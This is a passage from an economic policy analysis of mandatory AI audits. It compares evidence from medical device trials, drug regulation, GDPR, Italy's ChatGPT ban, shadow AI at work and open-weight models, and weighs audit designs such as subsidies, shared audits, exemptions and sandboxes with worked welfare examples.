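| The quality of new stents varies half as much | None | 0% |
| Trials are one-fifth as informative | None | 0% |
| Trials are five times as informative | 9 months | 12.6% |

Monitoring stents after release could do more than any of the changes to trial length. In the data, European doctors learned almost nothing about stents from using them, because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient. If monitoring had been as informative as a trial and had cost nothing extra, the EU could have skipped the additional trials and gained 15% to 18%. That is a best case, because monitoring costs money and, without random assignment, it is harder to tell whether a stent or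 the patient's condition caused a bad result.

The study can't show what would happen without safety rules, because both regions required basic safety testing. It also takes the invention of stents as given, so it leaves out research that companies abandoned because they expected expensive trials.

### American drugs after 1962

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman reached a much less favourable conclusion about drug testing. A 1962 law required American drug makers to prove that new drugs worked, using tests overseen by the FDA. By Peltzman's count, companies introduced about 42 drugs based on new chemicals each year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

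Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, lists his other main findings. The law doubled the cost of developing drugs but did not reduce the proportion that were ineffective. Weaker competition cost consumers $50 million a year. The law also kept off the market drugs that could have prevented sickness and death, at a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year.

According to a Cato Institute essay, policy experts gave studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly" reception. Comparing the years before and after a law can't rule out that companies would have found fewer new drugs after 1962 anyway, for example because they had already made the easiest discoveries. Eight years is also a short time for counting rare disasters that the law may have prevented. Grennan and Town add that Peltzman asked whether one change in the law had helped, not how much testing would be best.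 The two studies don't contradict each other, since testing could have been excessive for drugs in the 1960s and about right for stents 40 years later.

*Peltzman Revisited* examines two recent cases in which American regulators made approval easier. After a 2017 reform lowered barriers for generic drugs, more manufacturers entered and prices fell. The reform discouraged some innovation, but the gains from competition were larger. The faster approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had even greater net benefits. Both results fit the stent model. Doctors already know the drug that a generic copies, so testing the generic removes less uncertainty, and a month's delay does far more harm in a pandemic than in an ordinary year.

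### Apps after the GDPR

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, raised the cost of offering even an app with few users, though it doesn't require developers to have their apps audited before release. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect in May 2018. They accounted for only about 3% of usage, so losing them did little immediate damage.

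The fall in new apps mattered more. Launches dropped by 47%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations dropped by 40%. If developers had known which apps would succeed, they would have cancelled only the failures. Instead, the higher cost also stopped many apps that would have become popular.

Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would lose 32% of the value they got from apps once every app in the store had been released after launches fell. The loss is smaller than the fall in the number of apps because people can partly replace one app with another. The 32% figure applies if success is completely unpredictable. If developers can predict it slightly, as the 40% figure suggests, the loss is 17.5%.

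The 32% loss comes to about $29 per user each year. Janßen and colleagues used earlier research on what people would pay for privacy to value the reduction in apps' requests for sensitive data at $1 to $11. With the 17.5% estimate, the loss would be about $16, still more than the privacy gain. But they had little confidence in their conversion to dollars. If apps were worth only a quarter as much as they estimated, the loss would be between $4 and $7, and the privacy gain could exceed it. The law also gave people rights to see and delete their data, which counting apps' requests doesn't measure.

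A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused much of the fall. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated apps. Its store lost nearly 117,000 apps on one day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store was subject to the same law but had no comparable drop. Google also changed its review and search systems around that time, which could have discouraged new apps.

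Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected region to compare with the EU. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, while the share in six non-EU countries ranged from 38% to 50%. A law with worldwide effects could produce this pattern, but so could a clean-up by Google.

Other evidence links the loss of apps more clearly to the law. Within a quarter, 30% of apps that asked for sensitive data had gone, compared with 16% of those that didn't. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR therefore probably deprived people of some useful apps. But the true loss is likely to be smaller than the 32% estimate, which is based on the assumption that the law caused the entire fall in launches.

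### Europe's queue for medical devices

In 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices, which required more evidence on high-risk products before and after sale. The stent results suggest that this change was in the right direction. But devices already certified under the old rules needed new certificates, and there were too few notified bodies to issue them.

An early survey by the trade association MedTech Europe found that more than 85% of over 500,000 existing devices still lacked a new certificate. Half of the companies were giving EU launches lower priority, according to Citeline's *Extensive EU Medtech Regulatory Survey Reveals Scale Of MDR Hurdles*. IPN's *EU Survey Highlights Certification Bottlenecks Under MDR and IVDR* reports that in late 2024 a new certificate still took about 12 to 18 months at most notified bodies.

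In the stent model, a delay of that length brings better information because the maker spends the time running a trial. Doctors learn nothing new while a device waits for an assessor, so a regulator that demands more evidence without enough people to check it can lose much of the benefit.

Capacity has grown slowly. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) counted 39 notified bodies in March 2023 and 53 in February 2026. Over the same period, the number of certificates they had issued rose from about 3,000 to 18,000, and applications from about 11,000 to 33,000. One application can lead to several certificates, so the difference between applications and certificates isn't the exact size of the backlog.

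RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY, which found that more than half of device companies in the EU have reduced their product ranges. We can't infer from this how many patients lost a device they needed, because a company might drop an outdated product or one with a close substitute. The certificate counts also don't show how many injuries the stricter rules prevented. By February 2026, notified bodies had refused only about 3% of applications, and one of the main reasons was that the notified body wasn't authorised to assess that type of device. Manufacturers therefore probably withdrew or never submitted most of the products that disappeared.

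In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax its medical device rules, partly by ending the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). AI developers have a direct interest in the outcome, because many medical devices that contain AI will go through the same notified bodies.

### Financial audits of private companies

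Financial audits are a closer match for the Illinois AI law than medical approval is, because a financial auditor examines a company's records but doesn't decide whether its products may go on sale. EU countries require these audits even for many private companies, usually those above a certain size, measured by assets, sales and employees, with limits that differ between countries.

Breuer's *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?* used these differences to estimate the effects of the requirement. A limit of 50 employees, for example, covers more companies in an industry that needs many workers than in one that relies on machines. By comparing industries within each country, Breuer could separate the effect of the audit rules from other national differences. Because companies may stay small to avoid an audit, Breuer calculated how many companies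 the rules would cover using a standard mix of company sizes instead of each country's actual mix.

Breuer found that requiring audits for another 10% of the companies in an industry reduced the rate at which new companies entered by 11%. If new companies normally made up 10% of the industry each year, they would now make up 8.9%. Most of the missing entrants were small. Breuer found no improvement in productivity to compensate, but did not measure whether audits reduced fraud or helped governments collect taxes.

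By contrast, making another 10% of companies publish their accounts raised the rate of market entry by 6%, probably because newcomers could see where they could make a profit. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2018), Breuer reports that outsiders benefited from published accounts even without compulsory audits, and suggests that lawsuits and tax inspections kept companies honest. AI developers' safety reports face no equivalent of a tax inspection, so disclosure without an audit may work less well for AI.

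An audit requirement affects only companies that would not have bought an audit voluntarily, presumably because they expected it to cost more than it was worth. These companies also have little reason to pay for a good one. According to a ProMarket article, the EU requirements can increase demand for low-quality audits, with most of the benefit going to audit firms. The audits in Gujarat had the same problem until researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors.

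### What carries over to AI

Grennan and Town warn against applying their results on stents to other products without knowing how uncertain quality is, how fast the technology improves and how much tests reveal. AI differs from stents in all three respects.

Patients lost relatively little by waiting for a new stent, because the average quality of new stents hardly changed between 2004 and 2013 and patients gained mainly from greater variety. When Grennan and Town removed all the existing stents from their model, so that each new one was a bigger improvement, the best extra trial length fell from 16 months to 7. AI systems improve much faster than stents did. If every version of an AI model has to wait three months for an audit, its users are always three months behind. That delay could be a serious loss for a programmer but might barely matter to a shop that uses AI to sort résumés.

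A trial result stays valid for as long as the maker sells the same stent. An AI developer may change its system every few weeks, and customers can connect it to new data or tools, so an audit can quickly go out of date. In the stent model, a trial that was only one-fifth as informative was not worth requiring. But AI tests can be much faster. Stent trials typically followed patients for a year, whereas an auditor with good records can run a hiring program on thousands of past applications in a day. Frequent short tests could therefore be more useful for AI than one long examination.

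The stent trials were beneficial because doctors read the results and changed what they used. Heart specialists are a small group who follow new research closely, and Grennan and Town expect their findings to apply less well where users are not experts. A shop manager choosing a résumé program is unlikely to read an audit report in detail. An audit could still help if the developer had to repair or withdraw a program that failed. But its value would then depend heavily on the auditor's error rate, because the manager would not notice a mistake that a specialist might have caught.

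The other major difference is who is harmed. A faulty stent hurts the patient who receives it, and the doctor chooses it on that patient's behalf, so changes in use show what the information was worth. A faulty résumé program hurts applicants. If an audit exposed a bias and the shop kept using the program, Grennan and Town's method would value the audit at zero, even if the developer then fixed the program and many applicants benefited. Studies of buyers' behavior will therefore underestimate the value of audits that protect other people, and an AI audit could be worth requiring even if it didn't affect sales.

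## Do audit requirements push people to unaudited systems?

A company that gives up its audited résumé program still has to decide whom to interview. A manager may paste applications into a personal chatbot account without telling anyone. The company may run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. It may subscribe to a service based in a country with no audit law, or its managers may go back to reading résumés themselves. Auditors seldom examine these alternatives, and each may unfairly disadvantage some applicants, so counting every abandoned program as harm avoided would overstate what the law achieved.

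### How displacement changes the calculation

In the earlier example of a cost on every use, an audit that cost $20 per use and halved the $30 of harm made one in five users stop but left welfare unchanged at $20 per potential user. Suppose half of those who stopped now move to an unaudited program with the same value and harm, while the rest obey the law or can't get the unaudited program. Those who move value the program at $10 on average and do $30 of harm each, a net loss of $20. They make up a tenth of all potential users, so welfare falls from $20 to $18 per potential user, which is lower than it would be without the audit requirement.

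An audit that removed three quarters of the harm would raise welfare to $26 without displacement. The same displacement lowers that to $24, which is still better than no requirement.

X is zero in both cases because neither value nor harm changes for the people who move. The loss appears in D, the harm avoided because people stopped using the program. D drops from $6 to $3 per potential user, while L drops only from $2 to $1.

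The result also depends on how harmful the unaudited program is:

| Harm from each use of the unaudited program | Welfare if the audit removes half the harm | Welfare if it removes three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | $26 |
| $30 | $18 | $24 |
| $70 | $14 | $20 |

With the better audit, the unaudited program would have to be more than twice as harmful as the original before the requirement lowered welfare.

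People who would otherwise have paid for the audited program may also leave. When one does, society saves the $20 audit cost but loses the harm reduction. Welfare rises by $5 under the weaker audit, which prevents $15 of harm per use, but falls by $2.50 under the better one, which prevents $22.50.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the most closely studied case of people losing access to an AI system. The Italian data protection authority blocked the chatbot on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI responded.

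Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to release a new version of their software on a given day, a fall from roughly 2.4% to 1.2%. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, and releases recovered later that week.

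The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant overall change in output. Italian programmers were about a third less likely to resolve a reported problem on a given day. But the less experienced ones, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT made many coding mistakes at the time, which beginners may have struggled to spot. It may also have distracted them.

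*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, found that Italian developers' productivity fell 8.7% in the first week. Studies of the ban differ too much to give a reliable figure for L. AI systems have also become much better at programming since 2023, so losing one would probably reduce a programmer's productivity more today.

The evidence that people looked for a way around the ban is clearer. Italian searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day and averaged 21 points higher over the week. The number of people using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, and some people who searched may have given up. Many employers also forbid VPNs and Tor on their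 networks.

Italians who got around the block reached the same chatbot as before, which is close to the assumption of equal value and harm in the calculation above. However, a ban gives people a much stronger reason to leave than an audit does. ChatGPT's free version disappeared overnight, whereas an audited product usually stays on sale at a higher price. The ban suggests that some people will quickly look for a way around a rule if it is easy to do so, but not how many would do it to avoid the higher price of an audited product.

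### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies sometimes keep a new product out of a market even though no regulator has blocked it. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language models released by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rate, about 26% in the EU.

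GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, usually to data protection law and especially to its limits on training models with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. The Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and regulators could not yet enforce them, so we can't tell from these data what effect the rules will have.

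Britain's data protection law is similar to the EU's, so the difference between 11% and 7% may come from how regulators apply it. GovAI points to stricter enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, likewise blames companies' decisions to halt AI products on how member states implement the privacy law, including their contradictory interpretations of it. An audit law could have the same problem if auditors in different countries interpreted it differently.

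Europeans still had access to a good model during most delays. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the most capable model available, its web version reached the EU 71 days late, but European developers could build applications with it from the first day. Delays have become rarer, and GovAI found none among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. By then, GovAI considered US national security policy a potentially greater barrier to European access than regulation.

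In June 2026, Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. It said the law would force it to let other companies' assistants read private data and control apps without adequate protection (Apple, 2026, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*). The European Commission replied that nothing in the law prevented a launch and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). In October, Apple said it was working "constructively" with the EU on a solution (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*).

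Meta's assistant Muse, which can send email and make purchases, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 and reached the EU in December, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). Britain, which the AI Act doesn't cover, didn't get it until November, so at least part of the EU's delay may have been an ordinary gradual rollout.

A company can also use a delay as a bargaining tool. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman interpreted Apple's decision as an attempt to pressure the Commission. CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect such motives, while the companies say they are being careful. If a developer withholds a product to get a law changed, customers still lose the product's value, but that loss isn't a good measure of the cost of complying.

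Some products change instead of disappearing. In an October 2025 survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had not. Removing a feature can protect people. After the Irish privacy regulator took X to court, the company agreed to stop training its Grok model on EU users' public posts, as TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* describes, but Europeans could still use Grok.

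### Unapproved AI at work

Workers' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved, often called "shadow AI", is common, but the surveys mix different kinds of behaviour. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Of more than 32,000 workers, 58% intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding such tools on company computers, reports from the same survey that free public tools were more common than tools from the employer, at 70% against 42%. It also reports that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

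German survey figures are more modest. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) uses a representative survey of nearly 10,000 employees that public research institutes carried out in 2024. In it, 64% of employees used AI tools, but only 20% used them often. Some had started using the tools without their employer formally introducing them.

Bitkom (2025), a German technology industry association, surveyed 604 companies with at least 20 employees. Staff widely used private AI tools at 8% of them, up from 4% a year earlier. Another 17% knew of isolated cases, and 17% more suspected such use. Managers can report only what they know or suspect, so these figures could easily be too low.

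Only 26% of the companies gave staff access to generative AI, and just under a quarter had rules for using AI. An employee who uses ChatGPT at a company with no approved tool and no rules isn't escaping any oversight. A free tool may also be an approved one. In a large panel of German workplaces, Friedrich and Kagerl found that the share using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, and that most of these workplaces relied on freely available tools.

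A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, reported by Fortune (2025), found that only 40% of companies had bought official AI subscriptions, but employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools. The study relied on interviews at 52 organisations and answers from 153 senior leaders. A company could count towards the 90% with only a few such employees, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of workers use personal AI tools.

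Audit laws can't explain much of this behaviour, because almost none were in force when these surveys took place. Workers were mostly responding to company bans or to the lack of a good approved tool. Some disobeyed because they didn't want to give up a tool that made them faster at their jobs. Three blind or low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) described using AI on a personal laptop instead of a company device.

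The harm from unapproved use depends on the task. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists mostly everyday tasks, such as drafting documents, writing code and analysing data, but also support for operational decisions. Drafting an email rarely hurts outsiders, and the audit laws described earlier don't cover it. In the best-known incident, Samsung staff uploaded confidential source code to a public chatbot, which mainly put the company itself at risk. Samsung responded by banning generative AI in 2023. IBM has estimated that data breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of shadow AI, but these organisations may have weaker security generally, and IBM sells security products.

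Using a personal chatbot account for work is riskier for outsiders when the task is hiring. A manager who pastes résumés into one sends applicants' data to a company that the employer may have no contract with. The chatbot may rank the same person differently on different days, and without records nobody can calculate an impact ratio. But a current chatbot might be less biased than an old specialised program, and a manager who uses it only to summarise long applications may still make the decision carefully. An employer that doesn't know about the chatbot can't check which of these is happening.

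### Open-weight and foreign models

Running an open-weight model can be safer than using an unapproved chatbot. Applicants' data can stay on the company's own computers, and the model changes only when the company changes it, so test results stay valid longer. But the original developer can't see misuse, and a skilled user can remove the model's safeguards. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed ones, a gap that would matter for difficult programming tasks but very little for sorting résumés.

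Cost will keep many small firms from running their own unaudited AI systems. If rented hardware and part of an engineer's time cost $40,000 a year, a small firm wouldn't spend that to avoid an $8,000 audit. Small firms would more often turn to a free chatbot or give up AI. A large company with 20 audited tools might run its own systems if one engineer could replace all 20 tools and the law applied only to firms that sell AI systems.

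There is little evidence that audit rules have led firms to run open-weight models. Firms also choose these models for other reasons, such as privacy, price and independence from a supplier, so growth in their use would not by itself show that audit rules were pushing firms away from audited systems.

Open-weight models limit what audits of frontier developers can achieve, because the people most determined to misuse AI have the most reason to switch to them. If an audit leads a developer to block a dangerous kind of help with cyberattacks, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears eight months later, the block delays an attacker by at most eight months. That delay could still be very valuable if software companies use it to fix the weaknesses an attacker would exploit.

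A foreign service is easier to adopt than a model a company has to run itself, and it may be just as safe or may have passed another country's audit. The risk is greater if the provider has no assets or staff where its customers live, because regulators there may be unable to inspect it or collect a fine, and people it harms may have no one to sue. Italians who used a VPN during the ban were still using the same provider, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether a business would change suppliers.

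### Going back to human judgement

This is the only one of the four alternatives with direct evidence linking it to an AI audit law. The evidence is that some New York City employers gave up hiring software, but these individual cases don't show how common the reaction was.

The per-use example assumed that harm disappears when people stop using the program, but managers can discriminate too. Suppose everyone who gives up the audited program goes back to human judgement:

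| Harm from each use of human judgement | Welfare if the audit removes half the harm | Welfare if it removes three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $26 |
| $20 | $16 | $22 |
| $30 | $14 | $20 |

If people cause as much harm as the program did, even the better audit only breaks even. Society would lose less if those users all moved to an unaudited copy of the program, because each would keep the $10 of value. Welfare would then be $16 with the weaker audit and $22 with the better one.

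Human decisions may do less harm than software when managers make different mistakes from one another. If a thousand employers use the same screening program and it marks down mothers, they may all reject the same qualified mother, whereas a biased manager affects one workplace. But a developer can correct the program for every customer at once, while retraining a thousand managers is slow and may not work. Managers may also leave few records to examine.

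The harm from lower adoption varies greatly between uses. Passengers who gave up driverless taxis as safe as Waymo's would return to much more dangerous cars, while patients would lose much less by giving up a diagnostic program that performs no better than a doctor. If an audit reported the error rates of both the system and the people it replaces, regulators could judge the effect of a fall in adoption much better.

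### What keeps people on audited systems

People switch to an unaudited system if they prefer it to paying for the audited one. In the per-use example, suppose an unaudited program does the same harm as the original but is worth $15 less to every user. Avoiding the audit saves them $20, so they all switch, and welfare falls to about $10.60. If the unaudited program is worth $25 less, nobody uses it. When the audit costs about as much as people would lose by switching, a small difference in quality can therefore change whether they switch.

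A rule that applies to the use of a system, whoever supplies it, leaves fewer alternatives to audited systems. New York City's law applies to the employer, so an employer that buys a résumé program abroad or runs an open-weight model must still have it audited. *EADC* (2026), a paper on testing whether language models comply with the law, points out that the EU's rules can also cover systems used in the EU when the provider is elsewhere. People can still go back to human judgement under both sets of rules.

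Such a rule still needs enforcement. Suppose a shop that uses an unaudited program for 30 days would owe $45,000 in fines if caught. Skipping an $8,000 audit would save money unless the city caught at least 18% of such shops. If ten shops shared the audit at $800 each, catching 2% would be enough to remove that saving. In practice, the city has caught few violations, and many employers have decided that the law doesn't cover their tools.

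Buyers can impose their own requirements. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) evaluated 31 language models for use by the City of Amsterdam, including several European open-weight models. It ran the commercial models through the city's own cloud service and excluded models from providers whose data terms conflicted with the city's purchasing and privacy rules. A developer that wants a large city as a customer therefore has a reason to meet its requirements, wherever the developer is based. A buyer could demand an audit report in the same way, although Amsterdam's rules were not an audit law.

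Small shops rarely have purchasing departments, and staff don't always follow their organisation's standards. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) describes a survey in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. Thomson Reuters, which published the article on its website, sells AI products to professionals and so has an interest in the problem. Even so, a public body that buys only audited AI may need to make sure the approved tool is good enough that staff don't use another one.

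## Which audit designs prevent harm at the least loss of useful AI?

The specialised program in the earlier example disappeared because its developer earned $250,000 a year and the law required a $300,000 audit. Society lost a net gain of $700,000 a year. The audit would have prevented $75,000 of harm, half of the $150,000 that the program did to outsiders. The program would stay on sale if the audit cost the developer less than $250,000 a year, but requiring the audit would raise welfare only if it cost less than $75,000.

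A legislature can change who pays for an audit, who must have one, when it happens and how much work it requires, or it can rely on something other than audits. Each choice affects different terms of the welfare condition, which compares compliance costs (C), lost use (L) and displacement (X) with harm removed (S) or avoided (D).

| Design | Main effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Lowers L, but leaves C unchanged | Pays for audits that cost more than the harm they prevent |
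| Public auditors | Can raise S | Need many skilled staff |
| One audit for many deployers | Lowers C and L | Lowers S if the deployments differ |
| Exemptions | Lower C, L and X | Lower S and D if exempt systems are dangerous |
| Sandbox | Lowers L and postpones C | Has few places and can miss rare harms |
| Monitoring after release | Lowers L | Some harm happens before anyone acts |
| Random audits | Lower C | Need fines that small firms may be unable to pay |
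| Automated compliance | Lowers C and L | May arrive after the danger does |
| Competing private regulators | Lower C | May win customers by being lenient |
| Liability or insurance | Replaces audit fees with damages or premiums | Fails if victims don't sue or the firm can't pay |

### Subsidies and public auditors

If the government pays a little over $50,000 of the audit fee, the firm can make a profit and stay. The subsidy moves part of the audit's cost to taxpayers but doesn't reduce it. The firm and its users again gain $850,000 a year, outsiders suffer $75,000 of harm, and the audit uses $300,000 of skilled work, so net welfare is $475,000. That is much better than losing the program, but still $225,000 a year worse than having no law, because the $300,000 audit prevents only $75,000 of harm.

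A subsidy makes more sense when an audit is worth having but the developer can't afford it. If the same program did $700,000 of harm a year, the audit would prevent $350,000 of it. Paying the developer to stay and have the audit would then raise welfare by $50,000.

Public money can also make auditors more independent, as central payment helped to do in the Gujarat experiment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could come to depend on the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, since companies now choose their own. The think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to build up the market for outside assessment with grants and competitions. Britain's technology department,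 DSIT, also supports a private market, and its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* identifies quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the market's main problems. Money could help with skills but wouldn't by itself give an auditor access to a developer's records.

Changing who pays evaluators does not remove every conflict of interest either. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI evaluators, published an open letter in September 2026 asking all frontier companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) bars a frontier company from owning or governing the evaluator, having other significant business with it, or making any reward depend on its findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's longer independence rules for overlooking recent employment,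 past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator may also soften a report in the hope of being invited back, a pressure METR acknowledged in its own work.

Government auditors are another option. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, or a company's claims were expensive to check. Aviation regulators, for instance, design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

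On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings. They think private firms may be more efficient at auditing company procedures and testing models from the outside. They described how existing regimes divide the work but did not measure which regimes prevent the most harm.

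They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. At $250,000 each, 300 people would cost $75 million a year. That would be easy to justify in the earlier frontier example, where audits were worth $1 billion a year, but a poor use of money if those people spent their time checking résumé programs in small shops.

### One audit for many deployers

Suppose the specialised program is a vendor's tool that ten firms deploy, each with the same earnings, users and harm as the firm above. If each firm needs its own $300,000 audit, all ten give up the tool. If one audit covers them all, each pays $30,000. The audit prevents $75,000 of harm at each firm, so the net gain is $45,000 per firm, or $450,000 in total. Sharing brings the audit cost per firm below both price limits, which a subsidy doesn't do.

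The calculation assumes that a repair based on one audit works equally well everywhere. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) explain in *Regulating Algorithms* that this may be wrong because a lending program's results depend on its rules, which the lender controls, and also on who applies and whether economic conditions allow them to repay.

The result of a hiring audit can also depend on which employer's applicants are tested. Suppose a résumé program passes 50% of applicants with unbroken careers and 20% of those with a gap. At one employer, 10% of the women and 5% of the men have a gap. The program passes 47% of the women and 48.5% of the men, for an impact ratio (the women's rate divided by the men's) of 0.97. At another employer, half of the women and 10% of the men have a gap, and the ratio is 0.74. An auditor who tested the program only at the first employer would find almost nothing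 wrong, even though it causes a serious problem at the second.

Changes in the surrounding software matter too. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, an article in favour of outside verification, describes OpenAI's guidance that a model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and computing budget that come with it. A test of the model alone can therefore miss what the whole system can do. For example, a model that passed an audit as a chatbot could be dangerous in a product that lets it send email and run programs.

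In the example, the shared audit must work for four of the ten deployers to break even, since four times $75,000 equals the $300,000 fee. If it works for six, it produces a gain of $150,000, but the other four deployers still cause all of their original harm despite having a clean report.

A cheap local check could fix this. If each deployer spent another $10,000 comparing its own users and settings with those in the audit, and this made the repair work everywhere, the total gain would be $350,000. The checks would be worth their combined $100,000 cost if the audit alone would have failed at two or more firms. An efficient law might therefore require one full audit of the vendor's tool and a short check by each deployer, with a new audit only where the deployer's situation clearly differs.

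### Exemptions, and the case for uniform rules

Exempting small firms would restore the specialised program's original $700,000 of net welfare. An exemption is better than a subsidy here because the audit wasn't worth its cost. But if each user did $100 of harm instead of $15, the firm and its users would still gain $850,000 a year while outsiders would lose $1 million. The exemption would then preserve a product that makes society $150,000 a year worse off, whereas a uniform audit rule would drive it out of the market.

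An exemption based on size works well only if small developers are also less dangerous. Laws for frontier developers use thresholds of computing power as a sign of both ability to pay and capability. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that this seemed reasonable because, in 2023, only companies that could afford compliance could afford enough computing power to cross such a threshold, and models trained with more of it were generally more capable.

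The amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a less reliable guide to the developer's size and the model's ability. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can reach the threshold. Newer models also gain ability from reasoning at length before they answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. Critics add that a small model built for a narrow purpose can be as risky as a large general one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to avoid covering smaller companies by applying to models that exceeded both a computing threshold and a cost of $100 million. Other proposals would count a company's total spending on AI research or computing.

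Developers can also evade a threshold by stopping a training run just below it, training a cheaper model to imitate the answers of a more capable one, or dividing a business into smaller companies. The Illinois law limits the last tactic by including affiliates' revenue. Developers can also evade thresholds based on use, for example by describing a hiring program as a tool for organising applications and saying that a person makes the decision.

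The best argument for strict, uniform rules is that they are easier to enforce. If every employer that uses software to assess applicants must publish an audit, an inspector can prove a violation by showing that an employer uses the software and has published no audit. New York City's narrower definition rules out this check, so researchers there could report only "null compliance". The Center for Democracy and Technology writes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the city's law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour. It warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

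An effective audit law has to cover the systems and harms that matter, and a company shouldn't be able to use an audit as a defence against complaints about something the auditor never examined. A law could cover every developer of a hiring program without fully auditing them all, by making each one register the program and report serious problems, and reserving full audits for programs that make many decisions or show signs of harm. Registration would cost little, and the regulator could use it to decide which small developers to look at.

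### Sandboxes and monitoring

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies test a product on real users under supervision, usually for a limited time and sometimes with lighter rules. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. These sandboxes resemble the two-stage approval model described earlier.

A sandbox can keep developers from abandoning useful products by letting them test demand before paying for an audit. Suppose a new program has a one-in-four chance of earning $1 million and otherwise earns nothing. If the developer must first buy a $300,000 audit, it expects to lose $50,000 and never starts. If it can test the program in a sandbox and pay for the audit only if the program succeeds, the expected fee falls to $75,000 and the expected profit is $175,000. Testing the program on a tenth of its potential users also limits the harm to about a tenth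 of what a full release would cause while the regulator learns about it.

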